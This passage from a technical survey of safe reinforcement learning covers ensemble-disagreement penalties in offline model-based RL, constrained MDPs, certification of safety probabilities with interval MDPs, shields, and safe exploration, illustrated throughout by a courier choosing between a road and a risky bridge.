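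Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, NEUBAY, treats each network as one possible world and trains a policy with memory to do well on average over all of them. In their example, an agent chooses 100 times between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the log contains no plays of the second. A large enough penalty keeps the agent on the first machine for all 100 plays. Without a penalty, the agent tries the second machine for a while and then settles on the better one, so it loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

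NEUBAY also simulates much further ahead than earlier methods, often 64 to 512 steps. Offline learners tend to overestimate the value they assign to the end of a simulation, and longer simulations give that value less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight is 0.90 after 10 steps but less than 0.01 after 500. To limit compounding errors, NEUBAY ends a simulation when the networks disagree too much, so it still relies on disagreement to indicate where the model may be wrong. Over 33 benchmark datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it exceeded the best previous results on seven.

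The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the agent can try one action and later switch to another. A gambler who picks the wrong slot machine wastes only a few plays, but a courier who tries the wrong bridge may never be able to use what they learned.

### Does disagreement bound the error?

For a table of counts, statistics provides valid penalties. A neural network has no such counts, so practitioners train an ensemble, a group of networks that differ in their random starting weights and often in their samples of the data, and measure how far their predictions differ. The differences should be large where data are scarce, because nothing there forces the predictions to match.

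*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) supports this, reporting that prediction error outside the data is usually highly correlated with such uncertainty estimates. It adds that inaccurate estimates often make the resulting policies worse. *UNIQ* (2026) also considers disagreement a reliable indicator but notes that its scale depends on the task and needs calibration.

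The pessimism theorem needs penalties of the right scale. Suppose the penalties were 0.0002 for the road and 0.19 for the bridge. The bridge would correctly have the larger penalty, but its net reward would still be 0.81, so the courier would cross it. Dividing the bridge's original penalty of 2.9 by 14 would still keep the courier on the road, but dividing it by 15 would not.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compares the ranking and scale of ensemble disagreement with those of prediction error in a published model of a four-legged robot. The model uses an ensemble of five networks to supply a MOPO-style penalty. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. If the disagreement were a correct standard deviation, 68% of errors would fall within it, but only 4.6% did. Even one step ahead, before errors could accumulate, the disagreement would have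 had to be 6.6 times as large to cover 68% of errors.

Part of the reason is that the five networks share most of their parameters, so their predictions can differ only about what the shared part represents. The software also feeds all of them the same average prediction at each step. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%.

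A larger λ could correct a known, constant factor, but this one grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps. Correcting it separately for each horizon brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%, but over 100 steps only 84% fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%. Large errors, the ones a planner can exploit, were more common than the corrected estimates implied. Singh tested one robot and trained no policy, so how much these errors would harm a policy remains unknown.

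Calibration also depends on which policy the robot follows. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) applied conformal prediction, which sets an error limit from the errors in a calibration sample, to 192 recorded transitions of a robot arm. A limit meant to cover 90% of errors covered only 55% when they reweighted the data towards larger movements, which a new policy might make. Weighting each calibration error by how much more often the new policy would meet that situation restored coverage to 91%, but reduced the effective size of the calibration sample from 500 to about 73. Capping the weights at five reduced coverage to about 84%.

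This correction requires knowing the new policy and having some data from every situation it leads to. If the planner uses the corrected limits to choose another policy, the weights are out of date. Even when the weights are right, the 90% is an average over situations, so the 10% of cases that fall outside the limits may be concentrated in the one situation the policy depends on.

Models that predict an internal summary of camera images instead of physical quantities have a further problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type used in Dreamer, a widely used method for learning from images. When a simulation started in an unfamiliar state, the model tended to drift back towards familiar states, where the networks agreed even though the real system would have been somewhere else. If the familiar states were also rewarding, the model overestimated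 the return.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, changed the environment instead. Their model predicts how a block moves when a robot pushes it. On a slippery floor, its error in the block's position rose to 2.8 times the normal level, while disagreement among its three networks fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%. The networks made almost no use of the block's past motion, which would reveal a slippery floor, so Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied ensemble to help. No penalty computed from the old log could be guaranteed to cover a floor that changed afterwards, but users often hope that disagreement will warn them of such changes. A signal that compares each prediction with the outcome roughly doubled on the slippery floor, but it is available only after the action.

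Disagreement between models can fail even when nothing changes, as it does with the courier's log. If five models each learn from a random resample of the 100 clean crossings, no resample contains a failure, so all five estimate the risk as 0. Their disagreement is then 0, and so is the penalty.

Fellows and colleagues propose a check that needs no real trials. They compare the ensemble's average squared error on the data with the variance of its predictions, and tune the model until the two roughly match. In five simulated environments, using data they had collected to cover a wide range of behaviour, the true returns fell within the predicted range whenever the check succeeded. The check also flagged some small datasets as unreliable. But it averages only over the log. The courier's five models all value the bridge at 100, yet the check succeeds because they make identical predictions and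 are correct on every recorded crossing, so the error and variance are both 0.

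## Safety constraints, certified probabilities and irreversible mistakes

A policy's value is a single number, so a high enough reward can make up for a harm. Safety requirements usually rule out this exchange. A delivery firm might insist that no courier has more than a 5% chance of being stranded within a hundred days, however well the bridge pays. A constrained MDP adds such a limit to the planning problem. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the planner looks for the policy that

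maximises V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d,

where V_r is the expected total reward, V_c the expected total cost and d the limit. A probability can also take this form. If stranding costs 1 on the day it happens and nothing afterwards, the expected cost over the first hundred days, without discounting, is the probability of being stranded by then.

For a courier who crosses every day, this probability is 1 − (1−p)^100. It stays within 5% only if p is at most 0.000513.

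### A small error can break the limit

Suppose the bridge's risk is 0.0005 in the model but 0.001 in reality. The value of crossing daily is then 95.3 in the model and 91.0 in reality. Both are well above the road's 80, so a planner who cares only about reward loses nothing from the error. But the model predicts a 4.9% chance of being stranded within a hundred days, and the true chance is 9.5%, almost twice the limit.

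A courier who knew the true risk could still cross the bridge on a random 51% of mornings, which keeps the chance of being stranded at 5% and is worth 85.9. The best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise like this, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic.

Planning with a tighter limit protects against the error. If the true risk may be twice the estimate, the planner can limit the modelled risk to 2.5%. The courier then crosses on about 51% of mornings, the true chance of stranding is 4.9%, and the policy is worth 85.8. In general, if the model's prediction of a policy's cost is wrong by at most Δ, a limit of d − Δ in the model keeps its true cost at or below d. This error bound has to hold for the policy that planning selects.

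### What strict satisfaction costs

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculate how much data a planner needs under two versions of the requirement. Under near satisfaction, the policy may exceed the limit by ε. Under strict satisfaction it may not exceed the limit at all. In both cases it may lose at most ε of reward compared with the best policy that obeys the limit. With a simulator for every state-action pair, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are

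- near satisfaction: 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per pair;
- strict satisfaction: 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples per pair.

Here ζ is the slack, the difference between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

The first formula is the same as for ordinary planning with one known reward. The second accounts for the reward lost to a safety margin. To leave room for an error of Δ, the planner can mix the best policy with the safest one. The safest policy's cost is ζ below the limit, so following it with probability Δ/ζ lowers the expected cost by Δ. This can lose up to Δ/(ζ(1−γ)) of reward. To keep the loss below ε, Δ must be at most ε(1−γ)ζ, and replacing ε with this smaller error in the first formula gives the second. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Intuitively, a cost error of this size can make the best policy appear to break the limit.

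For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, near satisfaction takes about a million samples per pair. Strict satisfaction takes the same number if the slack ζ is 100, its largest possible value, but 100 million if ζ is 10 and 10 billion if ζ is 1. Since costs cannot be negative, the slack cannot exceed the limit, so a low limit always means little slack. Suppose the firm limits the discounted number of days a courier spends stranded to 4.7, which corresponds to a p of about 0.0005. Taking the road adds no stranded days, so ζ equals the full limit of 4.7, and the formula gives about 450 million samples per pair. A limit one tenth as high would require a hundred times as many samples.

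Nearly satisfying the constraint would take far less data here, and with ε = 1 it would let p rise only from 0.0005 to about 0.0006. But if the limit were half a day, the same ε would permit three times the intended harm.

Later results show the same pattern. For learners that explore in episodes of H steps without a simulator, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives sample complexity bounds of SAH³/ε² for nearly satisfying the constraints and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for satisfying them strictly. For long-run average reward, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the constraint limit by an amount proportional to εζ, and the number of samples again grows as 1/(ε²ζ²).

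The limit in all these results applies to an expectation, so what it guarantees to an individual depends on what the expectation averages over. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues adds a penalty for the constrained quantity to the objective, solves the resulting ordinary MDP, and raises the penalty whenever the policy breaks the limit. It then returns a random choice among the policies it found. With a bridge risk of 0.001, about half the couriers might draw a policy of crossing every day, with a 9.5% chance of stranding, while the others never cross. The average risk is 5%, but a firm that promised each courier a risk of at most 5% has broken that promise to half of them, unless it counts the random draw as part of the risk.

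### Certifying a probability

Researchers in formal verification often leave reward aside and ask for the probability that a policy reaches a target without entering a forbidden state. This is the reach-avoid probability. To certify it from data, they use an interval MDP, in which every transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. Givan, Leach and Dean studied such models in 2000 under the name bounded-parameter MDPs. Certification has four steps:

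1. Compute a confidence interval for each transition probability from the counts.
2. Share the allowed failure probability δ among the intervals, using the union bound.
3. Compute the worst case with the robust Bellman equation, giving the least promising next states as much probability as the intervals permit. The result is a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, and the opposite choice gives an upper bound.
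4. If the bounds do not settle whether the policy meets the requirement, collect more data and repeat.

Each repeated check adds a chance of error, so *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) allows the first check half of δ, the second a quarter, and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. The paper illustrates the bounds with an action that leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. If four of the first five tries hit the dead end, and the error allowance is 10% per estimate, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.32 on the probability of the dead end, so the chance of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. After 500 tries, the interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.55.

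For the courier, the certificate must establish that p is below 0.000513. At 95% confidence this takes about 5,840 clean crossings, five times the 1,185 needed to show that the bridge is worth more than the road, because the permitted risk is a fifth as large. With 3,000 clean crossings, the courier can therefore justify taking the bridge for its value but cannot certify that it meets the safety limit. If the 5% chance of error is split equally between the bridge and 199 other pairs, the requirement rises to about 16,200.

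The choice of interval matters even more for such small risks. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 5.7 million clean crossings for the same certificate. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude on their benchmarks by using better intervals and dividing δ more efficiently.

### A drone in changing weather

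In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) tested certification on a simulated drone that has to reach a target zone without hitting obstacles. The model has 4,096 states, and its transition probabilities depend on the wind, which varies from day to day. They drew 600 sets of conditions, learned a policy from half of them and tested it on the other half. For each set of test conditions, they learned an interval MDP from up to a million simulated flights and computed the policy's worst-case probability of success.

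The lowest of these 300 guarantees was 0.7100, only 0.001 below the lowest true probability of 0.7110. With 99% confidence, the drone's chance of success falls below 0.7100 in at most 2.7% of new conditions. The measured share was 0.3%. Knowing the 300 probabilities exactly would have reduced the bound to 1.5%. The other 1.2 percentage points allow for a few of the interval models being wrong.

A drone with a tight certificate can still be unsafe, since a success probability of 0.71 means that up to 29% of flights fail under some conditions. The result also assumes that new conditions come from the same distribution as the 300. Schnitzer and colleagues chose this form of guarantee because planning for the worst possible weather can be overly conservative. A user can also discard the ten worst test conditions, which may raise the guaranteed probability but increases the bound on the share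 of exceptions to 7.5%.

If the transition probabilities change during learning, ordinary confidence intervals are no longer valid. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses intervals that can widen again when new data conflict with them. The learner alternates between collecting data, updating the intervals and computing a robust policy, and the user can stop it at any time. When Suilen and colleagues changed the transition probabilities of a test problem midway, only this method found the best policy both before and after the change. However, the method gives up the formal guarantee, because its intervals do not contain the true transition probabilities with any stated probability, as Meggendorfer and colleagues point out.

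### Spending a risk budget

A certificate for one policy is of little use to a learner whose policy keeps changing. A shield instead restricts the learner's actions so that every policy it can still follow is safe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from interval MDPs. The shield tracks the probability of a violation that the learner is still allowed, and blocks any choice whose worst-case risk would exceed it.

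With a budget of 5% per hundred days, the courier's shield would allow more crossings as the log grows:

| Clean crossings in the log | 95% upper limit on p | Crossings allowed in a hundred days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0295 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.0099 | 5 |
| 1,185 | 0.0025 | 20 |
| 5,841 | 0.0005 | 100 |

A rule that labels the bridge either safe or unsafe would miss this gradual expansion, because one crossing can be acceptable when a hundred are not.

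In three simulated environments, the robust shields kept to the required safety level, while shields built on point estimates often violated it when the number of samples was small or moderate. Each safety figure comes from only three runs of 15 test episodes each, so the experiments are weaker evidence than the proof, which guarantees safety whenever the intervals contain the true probabilities. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

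### Transitions nobody has seen

Some safety claims cannot be certified from samples alone. Suppose the firm wants to know whether a stranded courier will eventually be rescued. If the daily chance of rescue is 0.0001, rescue is certain in the long run, but if it is 0, the courier is never rescued. A thousand days without a rescue are quite likely in the first case and certain in the second. Observing more days doesn't solve the problem, because some smaller chance of rescue would be just as hard to tell from zero.

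Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, prove the general result that no algorithm can certify that a policy reaches its target with probability 1 using a number of samples that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the required confidence. Checking a certificate that someone else proposes is no easier.

The problem becomes solvable if the learner knows a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. The learner can then estimate the kernel accurately and use the estimate to compute the expected time to the target from each state. In the learned model, this time falls by one per step on average. If the model is close enough to the truth, the time also falls on average in the real process, which proves that the process reaches the target.

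Knowing which transitions are possible also helps with ordinary certificates. On a 272-state model of a consensus protocol, the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues narrowed the probability to an interval of width 0.009 within 30 minutes when given the number of next states for each action. When it was given only p_min, the width was 0.17.

But p_min is an assumption about the rarest events, for which there is the least data. If every bridge that can fail did so on at least 1% of crossings, 299 crossings without a failure would show with 95% confidence that this bridge cannot fail. A bridge with a true risk of 0.001 per crossing violates that assumption, yet would pass the test 74% of the time. The certificate based on 5,840 crossings doesn't need the assumption, because it bounds the total probability of everything other than a safe return, including kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

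### Learning about a trap without entering it

Couriers have to make those 5,840 crossings to collect the data, and if the risk is exactly at the permitted limit, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will be stranded. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaces the usual assumption that every state is reachable from every other with the requirement that a learner recalled at a random time can return home with at least a chosen probability.

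The learner has to plan its return without knowing which model is true. Suppose the way back leads either left or right, with equal probability, and a wrong turn is fatal. A safe route home exists in both cases, but the learner does not know which one to take. Planning on the average model is also unsafe. If a door is equally likely to be always open or always locked, each attempt to open it succeeds half the time in the average model. A learner that keeps trying is then certain to get out under that model, although its actual chance is one half.

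Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. They plan on the average kernel and subtract a penalty at each state-action pair, equal to half the expected L1 distance between the pair's possible transition rows and its average row. Their method first finds the best policy for returning to the start state, then solves a constrained MDP for exploration. The resulting policies meet the original safety requirement, but the learner may explore less than it safely could.

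The learner cannot tell from this requirement alone whether the bridge is safe. Under the shield in the table, a single courier starting with 100 clean crossings would need more than 60 years to reach 5,840. A firm with a thousand couriers could reach that number within two hundred days, since one crossing each would bring the log to 1,100 and the shield would then allow 18 crossings each. But if the risk were 0.0295, about 30 couriers would be stranded in the first round, because the shield limits the risk to each courier and not the total number harmed.

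Moldovan and Abbeel stress that a learner must be able to learn about a state-action pair before visiting it, which requires prior beliefs that link different pairs. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies this idea to a simulated Mars rover, using a statistical model that infers the terrain ahead from measurements nearby. The rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater. It soon got stuck when the algorithm ignored the need to return, and random exploration eventually attempted an unsafe move.

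If the courier's ten bridges have the same design, they could share one failure probability, and 584 clean crossings of each would be enough. Schnitzer and colleagues pool counts this way when they know that two transitions have the same probability. The certificate is wrong if the probabilities differ. Suppose nine bridges never fail and the tenth fails on a crossing with probability 0.002. The pooled log will still contain no failures 31% of the time, but someone who crosses the tenth bridge every day has an 18% chance of being stranded within a hundred days.

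Using a trusted baseline policy requires less prior knowledge. As in safe policy improvement, the courier can stay on the road until there is enough evidence to justify taking the bridge. But the baseline protects the courier only while the courier can still return to the road.

A learner can also stop when the setting no longer resembles its training data. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a learner that imitates an expert. It sees the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only the states in the new one. It follows one policy that fits the training data and stops when any of a small set of other policies that fit equally well would choose a different action. For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that with enough data the learner rarely stops in the training environment and, in the new one, does almost as well as the expert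 until it stops.

They note that a policy that always stops is "trivially sound but useless". Their guarantee also excludes any costs incurred after the learner stops. This is reasonable for a car that can pull over, but not for a courier halfway across a failing bridge, who is still in danger after stopping.

### When an average is enough

Refusing to act can also do harm, and a constraint on only the harms of acting omits this. Suppose the courier carries blood to a hospital. The longer road causes a fatal delay on one day in 2,000, while the bridge strands the courier on one day in 10,000. A limit on stranding alone favours the road, even though the road has about a 5% chance of causing a death within a hundred days. The cost function should therefore include the harm from delay. The firm then needs evidence about both routes, and it may be unable to certify either. It must still choose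 one, and a rule that allows only certified actions does not help it choose.

Strict certification also rejects many good options. A bridge with a risk of 0.0001 per crossing easily meets the 5% limit and is worth 99, but the chance that 5,840 crossings all succeed is only 56%.

Many harms do not warrant a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a delivery firm wants at most 3% of its parcels to arrive scratched, and the true rate is 2%. After 1,000 deliveries, the standard error of the estimated rate is below half a percentage point. If 4% of parcels on a new route arrive scratched, the firm will notice within a few thousand deliveries, pay some refunds and switch back. The harm is frequent enough to measure and small enough to repay, and the firm can still correct the mistake after discovering it. An average criterion suits such a case, as long as the firm takes the average over deliveries on the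 new route and no single customer receives most of the scratched parcels.
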